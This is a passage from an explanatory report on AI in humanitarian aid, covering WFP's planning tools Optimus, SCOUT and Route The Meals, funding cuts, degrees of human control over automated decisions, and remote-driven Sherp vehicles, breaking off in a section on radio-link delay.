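# AI in humanitarian aid: planning deliveries, tracking conflict and keeping people in control

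## What humanitarian AI does and what human control means

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, medical care and protection that organisations provide to people in wars, disasters and epidemics. Aid organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan deliveries, forecast floods and fighting, search satellite images for damage, translate interviews and rank households by need. AI has no generally agreed definition, but *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) says the term commonly refers to a machine or system that performs tasks that would ordinarily take human brainpower, such as understanding speech or solving problems. This covers both chatbots and planning programs that learn nothing from data.

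Some of these uses save office time, while others affect whether a family gets food this month. People's role in these decisions varies greatly between systems.

### Who delivers aid, and on what principles

Governments pay for most humanitarian aid, and several kinds of organisation deliver it. United Nations agencies run the largest operations. One of them, the World Food Programme (WFP), delivers food and cash. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement includes national societies around the world and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that protects and assists people in armed conflicts. International non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as CARE also deliver aid, as do local groups. These range from national charities to neighbourhood volunteers, such as those running a community kitchen in Tawila, in Sudan's North Darfur, for people who fled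 the city of El Fasher.

Local groups matter more than their budgets suggest, because they often cover the last stretch of the journey. WFP's *Supply chain* reports that nearly 1,000 local partners do this for the agency. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) organises the joint effort and publishes a yearly appeal for money. According to OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, local and national partners had received 55% of the money allocated through its country-level pooled funds by the end of 2025, the highest share so far.

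Nearly all of these organisations profess the same four humanitarian principles, which OCHA (2023) defines as follows:

- Humanity: aid workers must address suffering wherever they find it, in order to protect life and health and ensure respect for human beings.
- Impartiality: need alone decides who gets aid, with the most urgent cases first and no distinction by nationality, race, gender, religion, class or political opinion.
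- Neutrality: aid organisations take no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies.
- Independence: aid stays separate from the political, economic or military aims that anyone else has in the area.

The principles come from the Red Cross. The UN General Assembly endorsed the first three in 1991 and added independence in 2004. They serve a practical purpose as well as a moral one, because an armed group that thinks aid workers serve its enemy will close the road to them.

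AI affects impartiality more directly than any other humanitarian principle. Software that ranks households must rank them by need, and a ranking that in practice follows phone ownership or ethnicity breaches impartiality even if nobody intended it. Data leaks threaten neutrality. The National's opinion article *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) points out that a system that guides refugees to safety could also show a warring party which evacuation routes to block.

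Humanitarian staff first assess what people need, usually through surveys and visits, then buy supplies, ship them, clear them through customs, store them, truck them onward and hand them out, tracking the goods along the way. This is roughly the sequence in CARE's *1.1 Role of logistics in humanitarian operations*. WFP alone has 380 warehouses and logistics hubs for this work. Where shops still have food, agencies often give money instead, and WFP transferred $2.2 billion in cash and vouchers in 2025. Giving cash means agencies don't have to ship or store goods, but someone still has to decide which families receive it.

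Errors do more harm at some points in this chain than at others. In *AllotNet*, a paper on software for allocating aid, Nowak (2026) distinguishes work in which a mistake wastes a trip from work in which it deprives someone of aid, and argues that technology should change the second kind slowly.

### The money squeeze

Interest in AI has grown while aid budgets have shrunk. Humanitarian funding peaked in 2022 and fell by 10% in 2024, according to ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025*. In January 2025 the United States, until then the largest donor, ordered work on its aid programmes to stop and later cancelled much of the funding.

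Official development assistance from the main donor countries, the standard measure of government aid, fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025 (OECD, 2026). After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the drop was 23.1%, the largest in any year on record. Humanitarian aid, which is part of that total, fell faster. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts it at $15.5 billion, down 35.8%, and attributes three-quarters of the fall in total aid to the United States. These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in December 2026. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects no recovery in 2026, with humanitarian aid 40.3% below its 2024 level.

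OCHA cut its plans for 2026 after the 2025 appeals received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. Its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need and asked for $33 billion to help 135 million of them. Within that appeal, a core plan of $23 billion covered the 87 million people whose lives were most at risk, little more than a third of those in need. OCHA described the choices behind the core plan as "excruciating decisions".

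By 7 December 2026, donors had funded about 71% of the 2026 appeal, according to UN data in Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño fuel needs* (2026). Aid organisations had reached 95 million people during the year. Another 31 million people with severe needs received no aid, which OCHA blamed on a lack of both access and money, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). The 2027 appeal is larger, at $37 billion for 148 million people.

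Many aid workers hope that AI will let them do more with less. Vinck and Pham call it "the technology of humanitarian austerity" in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*. They cite a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, in which 93% had used AI tools but only 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In a follow-up in January 2026, 95% had used AI tools and still less than a quarter reported a formal policy. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the 93% may be too high, but correcting for this would still leave a gap between use and policy.

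How much money AI could save is much less certain. The article in The National gives a rough guess that about 40% of humanitarian effort is office work and the rest physical, and that current AI might replace a tenth of human effort overall. Nobody has measured this, but the reasoning is sound, because software can cut the cost of planning a food delivery while somebody must still pay for the food.

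### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers methods that work differently and go wrong differently. Four kinds do most of the work in humanitarian aid.

Optimisation finds the best plan for a stated goal within stated limits. Suppose an agency holds flour in two warehouses and must supply three camps. Its staff enter the cost of each route, the stock in each warehouse and the ration each camp needs. The computer searches for the cheapest set of truckloads that feeds every camp without taking more flour than either warehouse holds. The plan is best only for the goal and limits the staff entered. If they forget to enter the ration as a limit, the cheapest plan is to send no flour. WFP's planning tools use this kind of optimisation.

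Prediction means estimating something that has not happened yet or that nobody has observed. Most predictive systems use machine learning, which derives a rule from past data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A flood model, for example, learns from old records of rainfall and river levels, and might estimate a 70% chance that a river will burst its banks within five days. Somebody still has to decide how high the chance must be before an agency spends money. A lower threshold catches more floods but causes more false alarms.

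Classification sorts existing images and records into categories. After an earthquake, a classifier can mark each building in satellite pictures of a city as damaged or intact, which gives rescue teams a map long before anyone could walk every street. Staff can check these labels in person, at least where the roads are open. But pictures taken from above show roofs, and a building's lower floors may have collapsed even if its roof is intact.

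Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text. Aid workers use them to translate what people say in interviews. KoboToolbox, a widely used survey data platform that Vinck and Pham co-founded, already offers automatic transcription and translation of recorded answers. This saves labour, but it can introduce errors that are easy to overlook. If a mother says that her children eat once on most days, and the translation reads "once a day", the survey misses the days when they do not eat. Vinck and Pham warn that AI used this way influences what a survey asks, keeps and highlights, often without the field team seeing it happen.

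Agencies can also use the output of one method as the input to another. For example, a delivery plan may rely on a flood forecast, and the manager who approves the plan sees the trucks and tonnages but not how uncertain the forecast was.

### Degrees of autonomy

The usual terms for human control describe how much freedom a system has at the moment it acts. An invented example shows how the terms differ. Ten trucks are to carry flour from a port to a camp, by either a short river road or a longer hill road. Software uses the latest reports on weather and fighting to pick a road, and a dispatcher sits in the agency's office.

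With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves or carries out the step. For example, if the software recommends the river road, the trucks stay in the yard until the dispatcher agrees. The most common arrangement of this type is decision support, in which software proposes or ranks options and a person chooses.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the software sends the river route straight to the drivers' phones, and the dispatcher follows the trucks on a map and can call them back.

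Under full autonomy, the software sends the route and changes it along the way, and nobody can step in. The drivers may still be human. Autonomy applies to a particular decision, here the choice of road, so an operation can leave that choice to software while people make all the other decisions.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the dispatcher doesn't respond. If the dispatcher falls asleep, a convoy with a human in the loop stays where it is, while one with a human on the loop drives on. Waiting for approval can delay food that people need today. Supervision works only if the dispatcher notices the danger in time, and a dispatcher watching forty convoys may not see that one of them is ten minutes from a broken bridge.

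Neither label guarantees much on its own. A dispatcher who gets a route every thirty seconds, with no reasons given and a manager who complains about delays, is formally in the loop but will approve nearly everything. Vinck and Pham therefore argue that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person can really intervene and challenge the system, and an institution takes responsibility for the result.

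### Four places where people can exercise control

Approval at the moment of action is only one way to control a system. People shape what it does long before it runs, and they can correct it afterwards. There are four places where they can do so:

1. Setting the goal. People decide what the system should aim for or estimate. The agency can ask for the fastest route, the cheapest one or the one with the least risk to drivers, and each request may produce a different road.
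2. Setting the limits. People decide what the system may never do and at what values it must act or stop. The agency can forbid any road on which an attack took place in the past week, however much time that road would save.
3. Approving the output. A person accepts, changes or refuses a particular result before it takes effect. This is the dispatcher's job when there is a human in the loop.
4. Hearing complaints. Someone with the power to change a decision listens to the people who bear its consequences. A driver reports that the hill road has washed away, or a family at the camp says that its name is missing from the list.

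People can have strong control over one part of a system and weak control over another. Nobody approves the route of a fully autonomous convoy, but people may have chosen its goal and limits with great care. In another system, a dispatcher may approve every route without ever learning that the software was set to minimise fuel.

Complaints get less attention than human approval, though they may matter more to the people who depend on aid. The National's opinion piece describes two refugees. Razia, in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, was removed from a food register by mistake and restored within a day because a chatbot passed her case to a person who could decide it. Azmat, an elderly man, could not update his biometric record, the body measurements used to prove his identity. An automated system cut him off, and he found no human decision-maker to turn to. These two anecdotes are little evidence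 of how often either outcome occurs, but they show that automation can connect people with a human decision-maker or leave them without one.

Nowak proposes a division of labour that uses several of these places at once. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". People set the weights behind the ranking and can veto its results. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so the rule is untested on a real caseload. When the money runs out halfway down the queue, the households at the bottom get nothing, although nobody rejected them. Who gets aid then depends in large part on the ranking, so control lies mostly with whoever set the weights and the budget.

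Aid organisations commonly say that AI systems are tools and that people must make, and answer for, the decisions that affect lives. The later section "Rules that require human control" examines the wording and force of this principle, including the ICRC's position on it.

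## Planning food purchases and deliveries at the World Food Programme

WFP plans part of its food aid with three optimisation tools. Optimus designs the ration and the supply plan for an operation in one country. SCOUT plans purchases and stocks for whole regions, and Route The Meals finds warehouse sites and truck routes within a country. All three tools support planning decisions, but staff make the final choice.

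This planning is difficult because the choices depend on one another. A cereal that is cheap at the market may be expensive to deliver, and changing the ration changes the load on ports, warehouses and trucks. WFP traditionally designed the ration first and worked out the supply chain afterwards, whereas Optimus calculates both together. On its project page, WFP lists universities and companies such as UPS and Palantir among the partners that helped build Optimus.

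*The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) explains the mathematics and describes three operations that used it. Four of the eight authors worked for WFP, so the savings reported in the paper are largely the agency's own figures.

### How Optimus works

Optimus combines two classic mathematical problems. One, the network-flow problem, is to find the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to the people who need them without overloading any port, warehouse or road. WFP staff describe an operation as a set of places and the links between them. Food from overseas arrives at a port and moves by truck to a warehouse, then to a final delivery point, where WFP hands it to a local partner. The partner takes it to villages, schools and hospitals. Each link has a cost per tonne, a duration and a capacity, and the costs can change from month to month, for instance in the rainy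 season. The network also includes local markets, which the model links directly to the delivery points because people with vouchers buy food there themselves.

In the diet problem, the task is to find the cheapest mix of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs. Write Rₖ for the grams of food k that each person receives per day, nₖₗ for the amount of nutrient l in one gram of that food, and qₗ for the amount of nutrient l that each person needs per day. The ration must then satisfy this condition:

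> Σₖ (nₖₗ × Rₖ) ≥ qₗ, for every nutrient l

The amount of a nutrient that each food supplies is the ration of that food multiplied by its content of the nutrient. The total across all foods must reach the requirement. Each nutrient has its own condition, and Peters and colleagues used 11 of them, covering energy, protein, fat and eight vitamins and minerals.

A second equation turns the ration into a quantity that somebody has to buy and move:

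> Dᵢₖₜ = Pᵢₜ × dₜ × Rₖ

Here Dᵢₖₜ is the amount of food k that must arrive at delivery point i in month t. Pᵢₜ is the number of people there, and dₜ is the number of days WFP feeds them that month.

This equation joins the two problems. In Optimus, the amount of each food that every place needs depends on a ration the computer is still calculating, whereas staff know these amounts in advance in an ordinary delivery problem. If sorghum replaces rice, the tonnages change at every delivery point, and so do the costs of purchase, shipping and storage. The computer searches for the combination of ration, purchases and deliveries with the lowest total cost.

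Both equations are linear, which means that they multiply the unknown quantities only by known numbers. Computers can solve very large linear problems, but if the number of people were unknown as well as the ration, the second equation would multiply two unknowns and the method would no longer work. Someone therefore has to decide how many people WFP will feed before Optimus can calculate the ration.

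### A worked example: cereal for 10,000 people

Peters and colleagues compare four cereals for WFP's operation in Nigeria. The costs below cover the whole journey from the supplier to the recipient.

| Cereal | Delivered cost per kg | Energy per 100 g | Protein per 100 g | Iron per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | $1.13 | 360 kcal | 7.0 g | 1.7 mg |
| Sorghum | $0.86 | 335 kcal | 11.0 g | 4.5 mg |
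| Wheat | $0.87 | 330 kcal | 12.3 g | 4.0 mg |
| White maize | $0.93 | 350 kcal | 10.0 g | 2.7 mg |

Suppose a ration had to meet only three of the paper's daily requirements: 2,100 kcal of energy, 52.5 g of protein and 22 mg of iron. A person would need 627 g of sorghum to get enough energy. That amount also contains 69 g of protein and 28 mg of iron, so it meets all three requirements and costs $0.54 a day.

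Wheat also meets all three requirements, at $0.55. With maize, 600 g supplies the energy for $0.56 but contains only about 16 mg of iron. A person would have to eat over 800 g, costing $0.75, to get enough iron. Rice is the most expensive, because it takes almost 1.3 kg a day, costing $1.46, to supply the iron. Sorghum is therefore the best choice for these requirements.

The demand equation then gives the tonnage. For 10,000 people over 30 days, WFP would need 10,000 × 30 × 627 g, or about 188 tonnes of sorghum, at a delivered cost of roughly $162,000.

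This simple answer fails once the other eight nutrients are included. The sorghum ration supplies less than half of the fat a person needs and little more than a third of the calcium. None of the four cereals contains any iodine, vitamin A or vitamin C, so no amount of cereal can meet those requirements. The ration also needs foods such as oil, pulses or fortified flour, and the best cereal then depends on what those foods supply.

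The Nigerian figures also show why WFP wanted to calculate the ration and the supply chain together. Over the previous four years, WFP had paid an average of $0.36 a kilogram for sorghum and $0.24 for wheat. The cost of getting the food to people removed wheat's price advantage, but planners who looked only at purchase prices would have filled the ration with wheat.

### Money, nutrition and numbers of people

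Few operations can afford a ration that meets every nutritional requirement. WFP staff therefore run Optimus many times with different nutrition targets and plot the lowest cost of reaching each one. Each point on the resulting trade-off curve represents a complete plan, with its own ration, purchases and deliveries.

In one example from Peters and colleagues, a ration that supplied 100% of the required nutrients cost $10.8 million a month for the whole operation. At 95%, the cost fell by 18.7% to $8.8 million. WFP could have used the difference to cope with a funding cut or feed 15% to 20% more people. The last few per cent are expensive because only costlier foods can fill the gaps that cheap foods leave.

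Nutritionists would have to judge whether 95% is good enough, and they would need more than the score to do so, because it is a simple average across the 11 nutrients. A ration that supplies 95% of each nutrient scores 95%, but so does one that supplies 100% of ten nutrients and 45% of the eleventh. If the eleventh is iron, the second ration could do real harm. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude and say they are working on a better one with WFP's nutrition department.

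The paper's best-documented saving comes from Iraq. In October 2015, WFP's office there asked for help redesigning its family food parcel because donations often fell short. The Optimus team collected data and practical limits from field staff and ran hundreds of analyses. The existing parcel supplied 1,844 kcal per person per day and cost $13.13 per person per month. The office adopted an alternative that supplied 1,841 kcal for $11.54, which was 12% less. Both parcels covered 69% of the nutrients that people lacked, so the cheaper one was no less nutritious by that measure, though neither met people's full needs.

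About 800,000 people a month received the parcel at the time, so the saving came to $1.3 million a month, enough to feed another 109,000 people. All of the saving came from swapping foods and changing ration sizes. The team found no significant savings in the existing transport network.

In Yemen, WFP had a different problem. In late 2015 it was feeding three million people and wanted to reach six million. Managers asked the team to keep the same foods and vary only the amounts. The team produced a table that set out how many people each possible food basket could feed at each level of funding. Three of its combinations make the choice clear:

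| Food basket | People fed | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Current basket | 4 million | $55 million |
| Current basket | 5 million | $70 million |
| Smaller basket, with 80% of required energy and a nutrient score of 90% | 5 million | $55 million |

To feed another million people, WFP had to find $15 million more a month or give everyone less food. Optimus can calculate this trade-off but can't determine which option is right. Giving four million people a full ration protects them better, but giving five million a smaller one leaves fewer people with nothing. The table did let managers tell donors what a given sum would buy. WFP updated the table every few months as the operation grew, and by 2019 the operation was reaching 13 million people.

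Managers need to see nutrition next to cost, because a cheaper plan may provide less nutrition. Peters and colleagues used data from Mali to test an extended version of Optimus that could assign either food or cash to each delivery point. With this option, the lowest monthly cost per person fell 13%, from $20.22 to $17.65. About 53% of people in the cheaper plan received cash, and the food they were likely to buy with it had an average nutrient score of 73%, compared with 100% for people in places that received food. Cash also has advantages that the score doesn't measure, such as dignity and freedom of choice.

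### Where people decide

WFP staff start by setting the goals. They can ask for a plan that meets all nutritional needs, buys 30% of the food locally and takes no more than three months to deliver, and Optimus finds the cheapest plan that meets those targets. An earlier version let users optimise other measures directly, such as speed or nutrition, but the team dropped this feature because calculations took three to 20 times as long. As a result, Optimus usually minimises cost, and staff have to enter their other goals as limits.

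Many limits come from knowledge that is not in any central database. Staff can require at least 300 g of rice a day, or rule out split peas because people will not eat them. In another of the paper's examples, replacing wheat with white maize would have cut an operation's cost by 26.5% and slightly improved nutrition. But Peters and colleagues warn that switching to sorghum or millet, however cheap, makes no sense if people do not know how to cook it. In Yemen, the team also matched family rations to standard package sizes so that staff in conflict zones could hand them out quickly.

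Local experts then check the results. They usually start by entering the office's current plan and comparing the calculated cost with the real budget. Any difference points to a cost that the model leaves out. Next they let the program search freely, and then they look for problems in its plan. An expert may say that a supplier cannot deliver in June or that a road is unsafe, and the team adds this as a limit and runs the calculation again. In Iraq, the team repeated this many times before managers chose a food basket.

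This gives people more control than just approving a finished plan. The experts can change the problem as well as reject the answer, and they have weeks to do it. But this account comes from the people who built the tool, and they had good reason to look for cooperative offices. Now that any WFP employee can run Optimus online, it is harder to know how carefully staff check its plans.

One of the model's constraints comes directly from the humanitarian principles. Peters and colleagues assume that everyone of the same type, such as young children or nursing mothers, receives the same basket and that "no beneficiary goes unfed". Without this rule, a program that minimises cost would drop the villages that are hardest to reach, because they are the most expensive to supply. Peters and colleagues say it would be unethical to feed only people in convenient locations. When money runs short, the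 model instead reduces the quality of everyone's ration.

But the rule protects only people whom WFP has already counted as beneficiaries. In 2025 the agency raised $6.5 billion of the $16.0 billion it needed. WFP's *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026) describes "real human decisions" about who would receive help first and whom it could not reach at all. Some operations cut rations, and elsewhere entire districts went without WFP aid. Aid covered 25% of acutely hungry people in the countries where WFP ran its emergency programmes, and only 13% of its in-kind food rations met the standard for nutritional adequacy. A supply plan can follow the rule while most of the hungry people in a country get nothing, because managers set the number of beneficiaries before the calculation.

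### Why the team shelved a version that handles uncertainty

Optimus uses a single value for each price, travel time and capacity. Staff enter their best guesses, and Optimus finds the plan that would be cheapest if those guesses were right, but in a crisis they are often wrong.

The 2015–2016 El Niño drought in southern Africa shows how much can depend on the guess. At the prices of the time, the cheapest plan bought about 30% of the food on international markets and the rest within the region. The team then tested what would happen if the drought pushed up local and regional prices. The best international share rose to 40% if those prices went up by 10%, and to 78% if they doubled. If WFP had kept to the original plan while prices rose, it would have paid up to $700,000 a month more than necessary. Waiting for better information was also risky, because international orders for many foods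 took up to two months longer.

Robust optimisation accounts for this uncertainty. Staff enter a range for each uncertain value, and the computer searches for a plan that remains workable across all the ranges. Such a plan might include buying some maize in Argentina at a higher price in case prices rise at home. Master's students explored extensions of this kind for Optimus and found that the computer could still solve many of them fairly easily.

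Peters and colleagues nevertheless put the idea on hold because the results were hard to interpret. Decision makers had difficulty understanding the plans, and therefore checking them and carrying them out. For example, a manager can compare the price of the Argentinian maize with today's local price and conclude that the plan is wrong. To see why it isn't, the manager must understand which price rises the plan guards against and how much each of them would cost.

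The team gave up some protection against bad guesses so that people could still judge the plans. That seems the right choice for a tool that relies on local experts to find faults in its plans. But staff then have to test different prices themselves, as the team did for southern Africa. If they run only the best guess, the plan will be easy to understand but may be wrong. The paper does not compare how the two versions would have performed in a real operation, so it is not known how much money or food has been lost through this choice.

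### SCOUT: buying food before a country asks for it

WFP may determine much of the cost of food before a country office plans its deliveries. The agency buys some food through an internal fund, the Global Commodity Management Facility, before a particular operation orders it. An outside evaluation, which WFP (2026) summarised for its governing board, found that food from this fund cost an average of $66 a tonne less than direct purchases between 2019 and 2024. The food also reached country offices in 49 days on average, compared with about 143 days through other channels.

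Buying food in advance can save or lose money, depending on where the food is needed. In an invented example, millet costs $300 a tonne at harvest and $400 five months later, and storage costs $10 a tonne per month. If WFP buys at harvest and stores the millet for five months, it pays $350 a tonne in total and saves $50. But if the need arises in a different country and moving the millet there costs an extra $70 a tonne, the early purchase loses money. Planners have to make this comparison for many foods, suppliers, warehouses and months at the same time.

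SCOUT does these calculations for the supply chain up to the receiving countries. According to WFP, it accounts for prices, transport costs, delivery times and limits on access, and the agency has deployed it in West and Central Africa and in Eastern and Southern Africa. Headquarters units and regional offices use the results to decide what food to buy, where to store it and how to deliver it. In its review of 2025, WFP says SCOUT has a new AI forecasting engine and credits the engine with cutting planning costs by 10%. Forecasts can help planners time purchases better, but they also give planners another estimate to check before committing money.

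SCOUT's clearest benefit so far may be speed. WFP reports that it has cut emergency supply chain planning from two weeks to one day. In 2023, staff used it to rearrange supplies in West Africa, which helped to prevent a month-long interruption of nutrition programmes for 270,000 people. These programmes supply special foods to people such as malnourished children, who cannot safely wait a month for them. The 270,000 figure counts everyone at risk from the interruption. WFP does not say how much its planners could have achieved by hand, so it is unclear how many people the software itself helped.

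WFP estimates that SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024, by replanning the supply of a single commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025. It has given the period for the $6.2 million total as both 18 months and two years. WFP expects SCOUT to save more than $25 million a year at full scale, about six times what it saved in 2025. Earlier, in July 2025, IPS News reported a projection of more than $50 million "over the coming years". Because the number of years wasn't stated, that projection can't be compared with the newer one or checked against results.

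### Route The Meals: which truck goes where

Once food reaches a country, somebody must decide which trucks deliver to which schools and villages, and in what order. Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem. The number of possible routes grows so fast with each added stop that people cannot compare them all.

A truck might, for example, deliver food from a warehouse to three schools. School A is 10 km from the warehouse, B is 12 km and C is 8 km. A and B are 5 km apart, B and C 6 km, and A and C 9 km. If the truck returned to the warehouse after every school, it would drive 60 km. A single loop through A, B and C, in that order, is 29 km. The order matters too, because a loop through A, C and then B is 37 km.

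Now suppose the truck can carry food for only two schools at a time. The best plan is to serve A and B on one trip and C on another, for a total of 43 km. If a bridge between A and B is too weak for a loaded truck, the best plan is to serve B and C together and A alone, for a total of 46 km. The software will make this change only if someone has entered the bridge restriction.

With three schools there are three possible loops, ignoring direction. With ten there are about 1.8 million, and with 15 more than 650 billion. Routing programs usually start with a reasonable set of routes and improve it step by step instead of checking every possibility. For example, they might move a school from one truck to another and keep the change if it helps.

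Moving the warehouse can reduce driving more than changing the routes. In the example, a warehouse next to school B would cut the truck's driving to 20 km, although the food would first have to get to the new site. In Haiti, WFP used Route The Meals to find new warehouse locations and truck routes for school meals, and reports that the changes cut both total travel distance and carbon dioxide emissions by 24%. Because the figures match, WFP probably calculated the emissions from the distance rather than measuring fuel use.

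El Salvador had a larger routing problem. Its government delivers food to thousands of schools using trucks of different sizes, and large trucks cannot reach some of the schools. WFP used Route The Meals to prepare recommendations, and in October 2024 it forecast that they would cut the cost of the last stage of delivery by 36%. The government had to decide whether to follow them. A routing plan is also less useful if drivers don't follow it. A driver who knows that a market blocks the main street on Thursdays may be right to ignore the planned route, but the planners will learn about the market only if somebody asks the driver why.

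### How much the software has saved

Almost all of the savings figures come from WFP or people working for it. The table separates the savings they say the tools have already achieved from those they expect.

| Tool and operation | Result | Status | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus, Iraq, 2016–2017 | More than $25 million saved | Achieved | Peters and colleagues |
| Optimus, Haiti, 2023 | $273,000 saved | Achieved | WFP |
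| SCOUT, 2024–2025 | $6.2 million saved | Achieved | WFP |
| SCOUT at full scale | More than $25 million saved a year | Projected | WFP |
| Route The Meals, first three pilots | $373,000 in efficiency gains | Achieved | WFP |
| Route The Meals, El Salvador | 36% lower delivery costs | Projected | WFP |

Other sources give larger totals. In a December 2023 interview with Root (2023), published in *How the World Food Programme is using AI*, the head of WFP's innovation accelerator credited Optimus with saving $50 million. The 2022 paper *UN World Food Programme* gives a figure of more than $150 million, but this refers to a decade of investment in planning and optimisation as a whole, including a management dashboard and a system for combining data, so not all of it can be attributed to Optimus.

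Even an "achieved" saving contains an estimate, because it is the difference between what WFP paid and what it would have paid otherwise. The Iraqi figure is fairly firm because the old parcel had a known price and content, and the office would probably have kept distributing it. SCOUT's savings are harder to establish because they depend on a guess about when and where WFP's buyers would have bought the food without it, and the buyers might have noticed a good harvest on their own.

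WFP has better evidence of savings from Prisma, a related tool that warns country offices about coming shortages and food that is about to expire. WFP reports that Prisma saved $2.37 million and 26,356 working hours in 2025, based on formal confirmations from 12 country offices. Those offices are part of WFP, but they know their own operations and have less reason than the developers to overstate the tool's benefits. The total excludes 32 other offices that use Prisma, so it may be too low.

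None of these sums is large for an agency that spent $7.8 billion on its operations in 2025. SCOUT's savings that year were about 0.05% of that, and the projected $25 million would be about 0.3%. Ordinary management often saves more. WFP's *Supplemental reporting on efficiency gains in 2024, highlighting the top ten initiatives* puts the agency's total efficiency gains for that year at $169.9 million, from 59 initiatives. The top ten didn't include Optimus or SCOUT. One initiative on the list, road building in South Sudan, saved $9.4 million because trucks could replace expensive airdrops. Better terms with shipping companies on port storage and delay charges saved $4 million, twice as much as SCOUT saved in 2024.

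Savings are an incomplete measure of these tools' value. In Bangladesh, Optimus led to higher spending. WFP's analysis showed that refugees needed fortified cereals, and after seeing it donors agreed to raise cash aid by $0.50 per person per month so that people could buy them. An analysis that leads donors to pay for a better diet may do more good than one that cuts transport costs, but the table above would count the extra spending as a cost.

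The best outside check is an evaluation of WFP's supply chain by the KonTerra Group, a consultancy, but it does not independently confirm the savings. The evaluation was done for the agency's Office of Evaluation and drew on interviews with more than 250 people (WFP, 2025). It found that WFP had introduced several of its planning platforms too recently for comprehensive evidence of savings to exist. Individual pilots had reported good results, but nobody had assessed the effect of using all the tools together in one operation. For examples of Optimus and SCOUT in use, the evaluators relied on a report by WFP's own planning unit.

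The evaluators analysed the cost of moving a tonne of food to recipients, excluding the price of the food. Conditions in the country, such as conflict and the strength of its institutions, influenced this cost more than anything WFP controlled. Software can find a cheaper route through a war zone, but that route will probably still cost more than an average one in a peaceful country. The evaluators did see signs of better purchasing decisions, as the costs of local, regional and international food moved closer together over time.

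The evaluation also found that WFP gives staff plenty of instructions for each tool but little guidance on what to do when aims conflict. For example, food stored near a likely crisis costs more but arrives sooner, and the cheapest supplier may cause higher carbon emissions. Senior managers in each country office make the final choice, usually case by case. In most countries the evaluators visited, managers put cost first and considered other aims where they could, but in Gaza they put speed first after the war began.

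## Remote-driven trucks for dangerous roads

Planning software can choose a road, but someone still has to drive it, sometimes at the risk of being attacked. Attackers killed 350 aid workers in 2025, injured 322 and kidnapped 235, according to the OCHA statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026). In South Sudan, at least 36 aid workers and contractors had died in the line of duty by mid-August 2026, more than the 31 who died in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for protection of aid workers in South Sudan* (2026). Action Against Hunger reported 17 deaths in one attack on an aid convoy in the country's Jonglei State. The yearly totals include office staff and health workers as well as drivers, so safer trucks would prevent only some of these deaths.

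Drivers also face landmines, malaria and epidemics, as DLR's *Remote-controlled access in crisis regions* (2020) points out. In South Sudan, floods cut off large areas from ordinary trucks, and flying food in is expensive. WFP therefore uses Sherps, amphibious vehicles made in Ukraine with shoulder-high tyres. They can drive through swamps and climb over obstacles up to a metre high.

WFP had about 50 Sherps in South Sudan in 2023, according to Farge's *UN food aid deliveries by AI robots could begin next year*. Each carries only one or two tonnes of food. At the sorghum ration worked out earlier, one load would feed roughly 50 to 105 people for a month. Sherps therefore suit isolated villages better than large camps, and WFP uses them for the last 5 to 50 km of a journey.

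These Sherps still have drivers on board. In a project called AHEAD (Autonomous Humanitarian Emergency Aid Devices), WFP and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) are fitting the vehicles for remote driving. The idea dates from the battle for Aleppo in Syria between 2012 and 2016, when aid workers struggled to get food into besieged parts of the city. Airdrops were expensive and needed large open spaces, which that part of Syria lacked.

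### How a remote-driven Sherp works

The plan is for a driver to take the Sherp to the last safe place and get out. An operator then drives it remotely from a control room in a shipping container almost seven metres long. Staff at a second control centre plan and monitor the whole mission. This centre can be far away, and DLR (2022) suggested that it could one day be at WFP's headquarters.

DLR's *Help is on the way* describes how the parts worked together in a test in Bavaria in June 2024:

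1. Planners at the distant centre studied satellite, aircraft and drone images. They chose a route by the slope, the type of ground and the radio coverage, as Halbgewachs, Angermann and Lechner (2025), in *Enhancing Situational Awareness in Emergency Response*, explain.
2. They sent the route to the operator's container.
3. The Sherp followed the route largely by automation. It constantly sent back its position and a view in all directions from its cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also had a landing pad on the roof for drones that could gather more images.
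4. The operator stepped in when necessary, using levers and pedals. Motors in the levers pushed back when the ground was rough, so that the operator could feel the terrain. Engineers call this force feedback.

AI helps turn the sensor data into a picture the operator can use. DLR's *AI-based Capabilities for Autonomous Vehicles in Humanitarian Operations* lists tasks such as modelling the surroundings, labelling what the model contains and locating the vehicle in unknown terrain. Software might, for example, mark one green patch as grass and another as weeds floating on deep water. In Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), Armin Wedler, who coordinates AHEAD at DLR, told the news agency AFP that the remote control uses older mathematics, but that the team could not process everything without AI.

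Wedler says the system has a human in the loop. By the definitions given earlier, the system in the 2024 test was closer to having a human on the loop for much of the journey, because the Sherp drove along its route while an operator watched. The vehicle stops if the radio link fails, but if the operator stops paying attention, it keeps going unless its own sensors detect the danger.

### When the link lags or fails

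A remote driver sees the ground slightly late, and the command to brake takes time to reach the vehicle. With a total delay of 0.8 seconds, a Sherp moving at 10 km/h covers another 2.2 metres before it starts to respond. Earlier research reviewed in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) links sudden jumps in the delay to unstable steering, late braking and disoriented operators.

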